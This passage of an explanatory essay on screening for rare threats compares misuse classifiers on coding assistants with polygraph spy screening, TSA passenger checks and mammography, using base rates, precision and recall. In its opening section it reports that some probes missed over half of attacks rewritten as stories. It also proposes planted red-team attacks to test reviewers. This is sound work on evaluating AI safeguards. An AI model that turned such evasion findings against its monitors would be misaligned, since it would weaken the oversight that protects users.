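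A classifier that meets the target can also fail the test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30,000 benign sessions and would flag at least one session 78% of the time. To show that such a classifier meets the target, a developer would need a larger test that allows a few false alarms.

All of this assumes independent cases drawn from the traffic that the classifier will screen. Sessions from the same code repository are often similar, and Alfano and colleagues note that their margins of error don't account for this. If 3,217 sessions came from 500 repositories and the classifier treated every session in a repository alike, the test would be only as informative as 500 independent cases, and a result with no errors would show an error rate below 0.6%. Adding more sessions from the same repositories would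 not lower that limit.

Only Google's set of ordinary coding prompts is big enough to demonstrate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, though it may be smaller than listed, since the paper's error rates on some attack sets imply fewer cases than it reports for them. None of the classifiers reached that rate. The lowest rate in the paper is 0.04%, about 13 false alarms, from a probe trained and tuned with the lower weight on missed attacks. That probe missed 21% of the short attacks and 53% of those rewritten as stories.

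## Polygraph screening of employees

American government agencies have long used the polygraph, or lie detector, to search for a few spies among thousands of loyal employees. Spies, like people who misuse a coding assistant, are very rare and try hard to look ordinary. Polygraph screening has a longer record than the screening of coding requests, and a scientific committee has worked out the errors that each choice of threshold would produce.

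### From chart to verdict

A polygraph records a person's physical reactions while an examiner asks questions. In the usual setup, described by the US Congressional Research Service (2003), rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen record breathing, metal plates on the fingers record sweating, and a cuff records blood pressure. The theory is that lying makes people anxious and that anxiety shows up in these measurements, but people also get anxious when they fear a false accusation.

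In one common format, the examiner mixes relevant questions, such as whether the employee has passed on secrets, with comparison questions about past behaviour in general. Liars should react more to the relevant questions, and truthful people to the comparison questions. The examiner scores each reaction from +3 to −3, according to which kind of question drew the stronger reaction, and adds up the scores. A total beyond one cut-off counts as "deceptive", a total beyond another counts as "truthful", and anything in between is inconclusive.

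The National Research Council's scientific review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) points out that these cut-offs are policy choices, which a programme can change to suit its needs. The council's committee found little awareness of this among the agencies it spoke to. Examiners also apply the cut-offs differently. In a 1981 experiment, six experienced interpreters read the same 30 charts and rated their confidence that each person was guilty. With the same cut-off on that scale, the false positive rate would have been 27% for the most cautious interpreter and 76% for the least cautious.

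### Known incidents and general screening

Police often use a polygraph when they question a suspect about a particular event, and a question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. In screening there is no particular event to ask about, so the examiner has to ask whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. One employee may react because she remembers carrying a badly wrapped report outside a secure area for a minute. Another who did the same thing may not react because she considers it unimportant.

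The base rates also differ. According to the National Research Council, usually more than 10% of the people tested about a known incident are guilty, while the share of serious security threats among agency staff is almost certainly far below 1%. The committee considered a test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly fails 16% of truthful people. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,800 would fail and 4,000 of those would be guilty, for a precision of 83%. The same test would have far lower precision among employees because so few of them are serious threats.

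Vague questions also make it hard to say what counts as an error. At the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 85 of the first 2,000 people screened showed a "significant response". All 85 then admitted to minor infractions, such as "pillow talk", and examiners cleared them. Some officials took this as proof of the programme's accuracy, but officials also told the National Research Council that the programme was looking for serious breaches. Precision was therefore 100% if minor infractions counted and zero if only serious breaches did, unless some of the 85 were hiding something worse. A coding classifier's precision similarly depends on whether its developer counts a flag as correct when the request violates policy or when the user has malicious intent.

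The committee also heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule. Interrogating 85 people who had passed might therefore have produced many admissions too, but nobody ran that comparison.

### What the 2003 review found

The National Research Council's committee estimated polygraph accuracy from 57 studies, 50 in laboratories and seven of real investigations. Its accuracy index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the field studies, so polygraphs detect lies about specific incidents much better than chance.

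The National Research Council committee nevertheless called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding. The median laboratory dataset had only 48 people. Participants were often students or military trainees, who typically lied about a mock crime and had little to lose by failing. Recall also varied widely, from 43% to 100% among studies with a false positive rate of about 10%.

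In studies of real cases, researchers need to know who was lying, and they often rely on confessions. But a failed polygraph can itself lead to a confession, and a liar who passes and never confesses may not appear in the data at all. The committee concluded that both kinds of study probably overstate accuracy in ordinary use, even when the test is about a specific incident.

It expected accuracy in screening to be lower still, but had very little direct evidence. One laboratory study of the Energy Department's screening test reported a recall of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 22%. The study's design favored the test, because when a truthful person failed, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation and remove that person from the study, but nobody did the same for liars who failed. Even at the reported rates, precision would be only about 0.4% if one employee in 1,000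 were a spy.

The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its accuracy index of 0.81 was in the bottom quarter of the results the committee collected, and the study did not meet the committee's minimum standards. Examiners asked about matters such as bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which are far easier to define than disloyalty.

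In several screening experiments, examiners could often tell that someone had lied but not which answer was the lie. That makes the follow-up interview unreliable. A spy who reacts to a question other than the one they lied about could admit to a trivial lapse in that area and satisfy the examiner.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated what these limits mean for screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected a screening polygraph to achieve. The table gives its results for a strict pass mark and a lenient one, as well as a middle setting from another part of the review. The precision figures are calculated from its counts.

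| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% (1 in 201) |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 5 | 1.4% (1 in 69) |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% (about 1 in 20) |

The strict mark catches most of the spies but puts 1,606 people under suspicion, nearly all of them loyal. The lenient mark leaves only 41 people to investigate but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, which is lower than the 99.9% the agency would get by passing everyone.

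A stricter pass mark misses fewer spies but wrongly fails more employees, and the number wrongly failed for each extra spy caught rises as the mark gets stricter. Going from lenient to middle catches three more spies and wrongly fails about 100 more employees for each. Going from middle to strict catches another three, but wrongly fails about 419 more employees for each. By the rule for when a flag is worth acting on, that last step is worthwhile only if catching a spy averts more than about 419 times the harm done by failing a loyal employee. This could well be true at a weapons laboratory if failing leads to a second interview, but it is much harder to believe if failing ends a career.

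A more accurate test would catch more spies and fail fewer loyal employees. If scores follow the bell-shaped curves the committee assumed, a test with an index of 0.99 could catch eight spies while failing only about 72 loyal employees, for a precision of 10%. A test with an index of 0.81, the figure from the Atlanta study, would fail about 3,400 loyal employees to catch the same number of spies.

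Misuse classifiers already do better than this hypothetical polygraph. With the lenient mark, the polygraph has a likelihood ratio of about 51 and a recall of 20%. On deployment conversations, the Iris Cyber Probe at its 1% setting had a similar likelihood ratio of about 55, but a recall of 73%. Its developers still have to trade missed misuse against false alarms, and they will get more false alarms per detection if misuse is rarer than one session in 1,000.

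Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Of the 9,959 people who pass with the lenient mark, eight are spies, or 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. The National Research Council found that many security officials believed a pass "clears" someone, which worried it because agencies seemed to be using lenient marks. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 290 people (3.3%) reacted significantly or gave substantive information.

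The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for about 15 years, would probably have done considerable damage before such tests caught him, even if he had taken three. If each test catches 20% of spies and the results are independent, a spy has a 51% chance of passing all three. The real chance is probably higher, since someone who can stay calm in one test can probably stay calm in the next.

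### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the polygraph argue that it has value beyond detecting lies from the charts. It may deter some potential spies from applying for jobs that require it, and some employees confess during the test. The Defense Department reported that its examinations had uncovered significant information about people whom investigators had already interviewed and checked by other means. The information usually came out in conversation with the examiner.

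The National Research Council accepted that both benefits were likely, but argued that they depend on people believing in the test and so are not evidence that it works. Psychologists have shown this with a machine that measures nothing but is presented as a lie detector, a technique they call the "bogus pipeline". In one experiment, researchers told students beforehand how to respond to a classroom test. When questioned later, 13 of the 20 students wired to the machine admitted this, compared with 1 of the 20 who were not.

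Evidence for deterrence was mostly anecdotal. The committee heard one example about John Walker, a former naval officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. His handlers had told him to refuse promotion to any post that required a polygraph. The test may have kept him away from some secrets, but it did not stop him spying, because he could do that from a job that didn't require a polygraph.

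Deterrence also has drawbacks. Good employees may leave, or never apply, because they fear failing the test by mistake. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers in effect suspended, sometimes for years. And if managers trust the test as much as the public does, they may relax other precautions that would have worked better.

The committee concluded that federal agencies should not rely on polygraph screening to detect spies. If they used it at all, a failed test should prompt a detailed investigation and never be the basis for a personnel decision. Doctors can often use an imperfect screening test because they can follow it with a more accurate one, but the committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph.

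A filter on a coding assistant may also deter some casual misuse. The deterrent is probably weaker than a polygraph's, because a blocked attacker can reword the request, while a spy who fails a polygraph may not get a second chance.

### Countermeasures

The score compares a person's reactions to two kinds of question, so a liar can improve it by reacting more strongly to the comparison questions. People have tried biting their tongues, pressing their toes to the floor and thinking of something exciting. The National Research Council reviewed experiments by Honts and colleagues in which brief training substantially reduced the share of liars the polygraph caught. Physical methods seemed to work better than mental ones, and the later experiments suggested that examiners were bad at noticing either.

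This evidence is also limited, because the experiments all used mock crimes and most of the positive results came from one group of researchers. The committee found no research on people with strong motives and extensive training, the people who matter most, but it thought it reasonable to expect foreign intelligence services to train their agents to pass polygraph tests.

Suppose such training halved recall at the strict mark. The agency would catch four spies instead of eight and still fail 1,598 loyal employees, so precision would fall from 0.5% to about 0.25%. An even stricter pass mark could catch more of the trained spies, but it would also fail more loyal employees. Loyal employees who fear a false result could also try countermeasures, though some of these techniques make truthful people look more deceptive. Several agencies also said they might treat anyone caught using countermeasures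 as if they had failed.

### Government use since the review

The Energy Department's programme had grown quickly before the review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), a proposal in August 1999 would have raised the number of employees subject to testing from 800 to 3,000, and Congress then raised the number to 13,000. Congress later directed the department to revamp the programme in light of the review (Congressional Research Service, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2009). The department ended general polygraph screening in October 2006.

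Other parts of the government kept using polygraphs. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, relays a New York Times report that investigators tested about 50 military officers and civilians in August 2026 to find the source of leaks to journalists, including leaks about a munitions shortage caused by the Iran war. Some of the country's highest-ranking military officials had to take polygraphs in the investigation, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, called the tests "more theater than fact" and warned that they can convey a false sense of certainty (O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*).

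The accuracy estimates behind this debate are still largely those of 2003. They may not have dated much, since the committee found no sign that newer studies reported better accuracy than older ones and expected only modest gains from improving the technique. Adding AI is one possible way forward, but critics argue that scanning speech, vocal stress or facial expressions with AI lacks scientific support and will compound the errors, according to Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*

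The leak investigation falls between a criminal case and general screening, because there were known leaks but the examiners asked about contact with any journalist. Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026) reports that the Joint Staff has about 1,500 to 2,000 people. If one of the 50 people tested was a leaker, the committee's strict threshold would have an 80% chance of failing the leaker and would wrongly fail about eight of the other 49. Testing all 2,000 to find the same person would wrongly fail about 320.

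## Screening passengers at airports

The polygraph review used a hypothetical workforce with one spy per 1,000 employees. Attackers are far rarer among airline passengers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks hundreds of millions of passengers a year, and in most years none of them tries to attack an aircraft. TSA has watched passengers for nervousness, sorted them by risk and searched their bags. It can count its false alarms fairly easily but has great trouble finding out what it misses.

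### Watching for nervous passengers

The TSA began testing SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) in 2003. Officers worked in pairs, watching the checkpoint queue for about 30 seconds per passenger. Each sign of stress, fear or deception carried a set number of points, which the officers had to memorise and add up in their heads. If both agreed that a passenger's total exceeded a threshold, they pulled the passenger aside for questions and a search. If the total then passed a second threshold, they called the police, who decided whether to make an arrest.

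The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined SPOT several times. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) gives the counts from May 2004 to August 2008.

| Stage | Passengers | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boarded at airports with SPOT | about 2 billion | – |
| Pulled aside for extra screening | 151,943 | about 1 in 13,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 | 9.3% |
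| Arrested | 1,083 | 7.7% |

If every arrest counts as a success, the precision of the first flag was 0.7%. It was no higher in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, when about 61,000 referrals at 49 airports led to 365 arrests, or 0.6%, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013).

Arrests are a poor stand-in for terrorism. The largest group, 427 people, were in the country illegally, while 209 had outstanding warrants, 166 carried forged documents and 125 had suspected drugs. TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any case. Someone who fears deportation has reason to look nervous near uniformed officers, but this doesn't show that a trained attacker would look nervous too. A 2008 review for the Defense Department, which GAO summarises, criticised studies for treating success at finding smugglers and fugitives as success at finding terrorists.

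GAO also traced people who had been involved, allegedly or by their own admission, in six terrorist plots. At least 16 of them had passed through airports with SPOT, on at least 23 occasions. One flew from Newark to Pakistan in August 2008 for training to attack the New York subway. GAO could not tell whether officers had flagged any of the 23, because the referral database contained no names, so they cannot be counted as misses. Even if officers had flagged all 23, and all fell within the period in the table, precision for terrorism would have been 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,600.

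### The 2011 validation study

TSA put SPOT into airports nationwide before anyone had tested whether its list of behaviours worked. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, published a validation study in 2011. It compared 23,265 passengers officers picked using SPOT's rules with 71,589 they were supposed to have picked at random. The study counted passengers as "high-risk" for reasons such as carrying forged documents or a serious prohibited item, or being arrested. Passengers picked using SPOT were 4 to 52 times as likely to be high-risk, depending on the measure.

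GAO found serious flaws in this comparison. The officers knew which passengers were the random ones, so they may have searched them less carefully. Randomly chosen passengers also started with few points or none, so they were less likely to reach the threshold for calling the police and be arrested. Many of the passengers recorded as randomly chosen weren't truly chosen at random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger in that place in the queue.

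Suppose the study's most favourable ratio, 52, was right anyway. The passengers SPOT flagged would then have included 52 times as many high-risk people as a random group of the same size. But SPOT flagged only about 0.0076% of all passengers in the earlier count, so it would have caught about 52 times 0.0076%, or 0.4%, of high-risk passengers. That is about one in 250. With a ratio of 4, it would have caught about one in 3,300. SPOT could have been much better than chance and still missed nearly all high-risk passengers, because it flagged so few people.

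Other evidence also cast doubt on whether behaviour detection was much better than chance. Reviews covering more than 400 studies found that people who judge deception from behaviour are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GAO interviewed 25 behaviour officers, and 21 of them said that officers could interpret some of the signs differently. Over two years, officers' referral rates ranged from none to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers had no part in any referral. Most of the variation that GAO could explain came from the airport where an officer worked. Some airports may attract more nervous passengers, but officers may also have been applying different standards.

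In a small study of a similar programme in another country, security staff followed up more often on passengers chosen for their behaviour than on passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared those chosen for their behaviour with people of similar physical appearance. They concluded that the programme's apparent success had more to do with profiling than with behaviour.

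TSA later shortened its list to 36 indicators and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (July 2017) found valid evidence for only eight of the indicators. Of the 178 sources, 175 did not support the indicators for which TSA had cited them, and most were news articles, opinion pieces and the like. TSA had begun moving its behaviour officers into ordinary checkpoint jobs in 2016, but it kept the method. HSToday reports that TSA began training screeners on the 36 indicators in August 2017.

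### Deterrence and other crimes

TSA (2010) defended SPOT as an added layer of security that helped deter terrorists as well as detect them. It also pointed to more than 1,800 arrests, especially the 2008 arrest of a man with explosive components at Orlando airport.

The Orlando case is the best evidence for SPOT because it involved explosives. But one find in several years is little evidence of how many similar people officers missed. The other arrests are evidence for SPOT only if officers would have made fewer by questioning passengers at random. The 427 immigration arrests came to 0.28% of referrals. If at least 0.28% of all air travellers were in the country illegally, officers could have made just as many of these arrests by questioning the same number of randomly chosen passengers equally thoroughly.

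These arrests were also expensive. TSA spent about $398 million on SPOT at 176 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. The airports in GAO's sample had 365 arrests. If the other airports together had the same number, each arrest cost about $545,000. Ordinary police work could surely catch people with outstanding warrants for less.

SPOT's main problem was the cost of its staff, not its false alarms. A referral took 13 minutes on average, so a wrong one did little harm. If preventing an attack is worth $1 billion and a needless referral costs $100, acting on a flag is worthwhile even if only 1 flag in 10 million is correct. But SPOT also needed about 3,000 officers to watch queues, at roughly $200 million a year. To justify that expense, it had to prevent one such attack every five years. If it caught one attacker in 250, about 250 people would have had to attempt attacks in that time. Nowhere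 near that many did, so the case for SPOT depends almost entirely on deterrence.

Screening could plausibly deter attackers even if the officers aren't good at reading faces, just as the polygraph can produce confessions without detecting lies. But GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), a broader audit published that September, found that TSA had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its measures. Those measures include the air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights at a cost of about $800 million a year. Officials noted that nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 2002, but locked and reinforced cockpit doors or passengers who now know to fight back could explain that equally well.

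### Lists of risky and trusted travellers

TSA can also assess passengers before they reach the checkpoint. Its Secure Flight system compares every passenger with government watch lists. Another programme, Quiet Skies, looked for people who were on no such list but whom TSA's rules marked as a possible risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program* dates the programme to 2012 and describes how TSA expanded it in 2018, when air marshals began observing these passengers in airports and on flights.

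The department's inspector general found that TSA had not developed goals or measures that could show whether Quiet Skies worked (summary in DHS OIG, 2020). *TSA Quiet Skies Under Fire*, an article on the travel site The Points Guy, reports from the same audit that the programme led TSA to deny travel to one passenger in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. The department ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. A letter from the House Oversight Committee (2025) puts its cost at $200 million a year and cites the department's statement that the programme had not prevented a single terrorist attack.

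The department also accused earlier officials of using the programme for political ends, and the committee's chairman considered the accusation confirmed. The senior Democrat on another committee called it a lie in *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025).

TSA spent money on Quiet Skies for years without any way to tell whether it worked. This is a stronger criticism than the programme's failure to prevent an attack, because even a perfect programme would have prevented none if no passenger on the flights it covered was planning one.

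Harper (2025) argues in *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing* that no such programme could have worked well. Police can learn what burglary or fraud looks like because they see so much of it, but there have been too few terrorist attacks to reveal a pattern. He adds that lists keep growing because officials who leave a doubtful person off will be blamed if that person later attacks. His argument may be too pessimistic about lists based on specific intelligence, such as a suspect's contact with a known terrorist cell, but it is a strong objection to general rules about who seems risky, which Quiet Skies apparently used.

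PreCheck, which TSA launched in 2011, instead looks for people who are unlikely to be dangerous. Travellers pay a fee, give their fingerprints and pass a background check. In the version GAO describes, they still went through a metal detector and had their bags X-rayed, but could keep on their shoes, belts and light jackets. TSA has also used travel data to label some passengers low-risk for a single flight without an application. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that TSA had wrongly given this label to a convicted felon who had once belonged to a domestic terrorist group. A screener recognised the traveller from news coverage and told a supervisor, who let the lighter screening go ahead.

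A background check can lower the base rate of attackers in the trusted group, and screeners can spend the time saved on everyone else. But an attacker then knows which group to join. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pointed out that a terrorist cell could send its members on harmless trips to see who receives extra screening, then assign the attack to someone who never does. Verified access to a coding assistant has the same problem.

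### How much extra attention a risky person should get

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that checking passengers in proportion to their risk can be no better than choosing them at random, even if the risk estimates are perfect. Under such a policy, someone who is 100 times as likely to be dangerous gets 100 times as many checks.

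Suppose that one person in a population is an attacker, and that staff will recognise the attacker at the first check. They choose people over and over, with no record of whom they have already checked. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the attacker, and qᵢ the share of checks that fall on that person. If person i is the attacker, staff will need 1 ÷ qᵢ checks on average, so the expected number overall is:

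expected checks = sum of (pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) over everyone

If checks are proportional to risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so each person adds 1 to the sum. The sum therefore equals the size of the population, as it does when everyone is equally likely to be checked. Proportional checking finds a high-risk attacker quickly, but it wastes so many checks on the same innocent high-risk people that a low-risk attacker goes undetected for a very long time. The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

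For example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 travellers are high-risk, and that the attacker is equally likely to be one of those 100 or one of the other 9,900. Each high-risk traveller is then 99 times as likely to be the attacker as each of the other 9,900.

| How staff choose | Share of checks on the 100 | Expected checks if the attacker is high-risk | Expected checks if the attacker is low-risk | Average |
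|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone equally | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 200 | 19,800 | 10,000 |
| By the square root of risk | 9.1% | 1,095 | 10,895 | 5,995 |

Under the square-root rule, staff check a high-risk traveller about ten times as often as anyone else, rather than 99 times, and need about 40% fewer checks on average.

This result depends heavily on staff not remembering whom they have checked. If they could keep a record and check each person only once, starting with the 100 high-risk travellers, they would need about 2,550 checks on average. The result also fails if a check can reveal the attacker only on the day of the attack, when the bomb is in the bag. If staff have time for 100 checks that day, checking the 100 high-risk travellers gives them a 50% chance of finding the attacker, which is higher than for any other choice. Press's rule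 therefore suits repeated checks that could expose an attacker at any time better than a single search for a bomb.

The risk estimates are also never perfect, and by Harper's argument, those for terrorism may be close to guesses. This is another reason to spread the checks more widely, because a system that never checks people with low scores will miss every attacker who is wrongly given a low score.

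### Why people miss rare targets

A fixed classifier has the same recall on a given kind of attack whether attacks are common or rare, but people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, somewhat like X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did, although the tools were no harder to see when they were rare.

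In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) traced the effect to a change in the volunteers' threshold. The volunteers could still tell the two kinds of picture apart as well as before, but they had come to expect "no" and wanted more evidence before saying "yes". That higher threshold is quite reasonable if every mistake is equally bad, and it is close to what Meehl and Rosen recommended for clinicians, but it is wrong when a miss could mean a bomb on an aircraft.

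The experiments probably understate the problem at airports, where real bombs are far rarer than one bag in 100. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. The rarer an item was, the more often players missed it, and they missed the rarest items very often.

Some of the misses may be slips, in which people press "no" out of habit after hundreds of empty pictures and notice the target a moment too late. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the effect went away. Corrections helped much less in later experiments with harder pictures, so an "undo" button is worth having but won't solve the problem.

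The most promising remedy is practice with frequent targets. Wolfe and colleagues failed in several attempts to make volunteers more cautious. They succeeded when they interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and volunteers learned at once whether they had been right. The volunteers then kept the better threshold for a while after targets became rare again.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) repeated this with 125 newly trained TSA officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The officers searched simulated bags, first with threats in at most 5% of them, then with threats in half of them and feedback on every answer, and finally at the low rate again. They found more threats when threats were common, and did better in the last round than in the first. Because the last round came straight after the one with frequent threats,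 the study can't show whether the benefit would last a whole shift. The task was close to the officers' real job, but they were beginners, and experienced screeners might react differently.

TSA's X-ray machines can already project images of guns and explosives into the pictures of passengers' bags, and the screener has to spot the fake threat and call for a search. Screeners therefore see apparent threats more often, and TSA can score how well they detect them. But GAO found that the national data for fiscal years 2009 to 2014 were incomplete because TSA could not supply scores for every airport.

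### Measuring what gets through

An airport can't work out its recall from real attackers, because the number who try and the number it catches are both usually zero. When someone gets a weapon through, staff may never hear about it, since a passenger who finds a forgotten gun after landing has little reason to report it. Airports can learn something about precision from seized weapons, arrests and complaints, but almost nothing about recall.

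Measures of other things can easily fill this gap. GAO reports that Secure Flight vetted 100% of more than 816 million passenger records in fiscal year 2015, yet TSA had no way to measure how often the program failed to recognise someone on a watch list. In the same year, nearly 95% of screeners passed every part of their annual proficiency review on the first attempt. These reviews tested whether screeners could carry out pat-downs, bag searches and other tasks when they knew they were being tested.

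In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners therefore caught three of 70, a recall of 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%. The testers knew the procedures and were trying to exploit weaknesses, so screeners would probably catch a larger share of ordinary smugglers. In 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in a new round of tests. The official results remain classified.

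In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat, at 40 airports, the covert tests that local TSA staff normally ran. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, which suggests that TSA's own figures had been too high. Screeners may have recognised the local testers or heard that a test was coming. TSA has since added tests run from its headquarters, and in 2017 officials said it ran about 12,000 covert tests a year, a third of them from headquarters.

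That is plenty for a national estimate, but it is only about 27 tests per airport. If screeners at one airport catch 22 of 27 test items, their true recall could be from about 63% to 92%. Estimating a recall of around 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 tests. Testers can create as many positive cases as they need, so measuring recall is still far easier than measuring a very low false positive rate, which can take tens of thousands of clean cases.

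A company that screens coding requests could test its system the same way, by having outsiders submit planted attacks from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many get through. The people who review flagged requests would not be told about the test beforehand. Replaying old attacks against the classifier alone would be cheaper, but it would not show whether a reviewer who had just dismissed 200 false alarms would notice a real attack. The planted attacks would also give reviewers some practice at spotting attacks, if they were told afterwards which requests were planted.

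Planted tests measure recall only for attacks that the testers think of, and screeners soon learn what to look for if the set of tests is fixed. Researchers at a department-funded university centre suggested to GAO that covert testers should choose their own method of attack. TSA could then get some evidence about deterrence by seeing which defences the testers avoid as well as which ones they beat.

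## Cancer screening

Doctors know the precision and recall of cancer screening much better than TSA knows those of airport screening, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious lump is cancer, and many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years. In the United States, about 13 of every 14 women whom radiologists flag after a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) do not have cancer, yet the major medical bodies recommend the test. Most of the people a newer blood test flags do have cancer, but the test did not meet the main goal of its largest trial.

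### Mammography step by step

A woman who attends screening in Germany has four X-ray images taken, and two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, doctors decide at a consensus meeting whether to call her back for more imaging, such as an ultrasound. If the new images also look suspicious, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy) and a pathologist examines it. American practice is similar, but usually only one radiologist reads the first images.

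The American figures below come from *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) and cover 458,175 screens with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional mammogram. The German figures come from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) and cover 461,818 women. Radiologists read some of these women's images with the help of AI.

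| Per 1,000 screens | United States, 2011–2018 | Germany, 2021–2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sent to a consensus meeting | – | 118 |
| Called back for more imaging | 83 | 42 |
| Advised to have a biopsy | 16 | 10 |
| Cancers found | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Precision of a call-back | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Precision of a biopsy recommendation | 32% | 60% |

In the American data, about one screen in 152 was of a woman diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists flagged 87.4% of those screens and 7.8% of the others for a call-back, so the likelihood ratio of a call-back was only about 11, compared with 90 for the coding screen in the running example. A call-back raised the odds of cancer from 1:151 to about 1:13. After extra imaging, doctors advised a biopsy for 92% of the called-back women who had cancer and 14% of those who didn't. The likelihood ratio of that advice was about 6, which raised the odds to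 roughly 1:2. Neither step is strong evidence by itself, but together they limit biopsy, the one painful test, to 16 women in 1,000.

Most false alarms end at the imaging stage. American radiologists called back 78 of every 1,000 women needlessly. About 66 of those 78 were never advised to have a biopsy, though some had to return for another scan six months later.

Precision is much higher in Wales. Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026) gives a call-back rate of 3.6% and 9.8 cancers found per 1,000 women, so about 27% of call-backs led to a cancer diagnosis. This is partly because Welsh women are screened every three years, while most American women in these studies went about once a year. The longer gap gives more cancers time to grow between screens, which raises the base rate. England, which also screens every three years, found 9.0 cancers per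 1,000 women in 2024–25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Welsh radiologists also call women back less than half as often as American ones do. Their call-back rate is 5.0% at a woman's first screen and 3.1% at later ones, when they can compare the new images with old ones.

A low call-back rate may mean more missed cancers, but this is hard to check across countries because the measured share of cancers found depends on how long women are followed after a screen. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that the German programme found about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016, well below the American 87%. German women wait two years between screens, and a cancer that appears in the second year counts as a miss for the German programme but would fall outside the American study's one-year follow-up.

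### False alarms over ten years

A woman who has regular mammograms has many chances to be called back when she doesn't have cancer. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) uses almost three million American mammograms to estimate how often this happens.

| Ten years of screening | At least one false call-back | At least one needless biopsy recommendation |
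|---|---:|---:|
| Every year, tomosynthesis | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Every year, ordinary digital mammogram | 56.3% | 11.7% |
| Every two years, tomosynthesis | 35.7% | 6.6% |
| Every two years, ordinary digital mammogram | 38.1% | 6.7% |

These estimates leave out a woman's first mammogram, when American radiologists call back about one in five, so the true totals are higher.

The formula for repeated independent checks comes close to these results. With tomosynthesis, 6.8% of annual screens were false alarms, which would give a 50.5% chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent screens, compared with the estimated 49.6%. False alarms in mammography thus seem to cluster only slightly, although some women get more than others. Among women in their forties who have annual tomosynthesis, the ten-year chance of a false alarm is 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for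 those with extremely dense ones.

Switching from annual screening to screening every two years prevents far more false alarms than switching to the better machine. Ho and colleagues also cite research finding that the two schedules have similar benefits for most women. Women at high risk of an advanced cancer may be an exception.

A false call-back can cause anxiety and distress, which may pass quickly, as well as medical bills and lost working time. A needless biopsy adds pain, scarring and a risk of infection. A repeat scan can spare a woman the biopsy but makes her wait six months for an answer.

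### AI as a way to allocate radiologists

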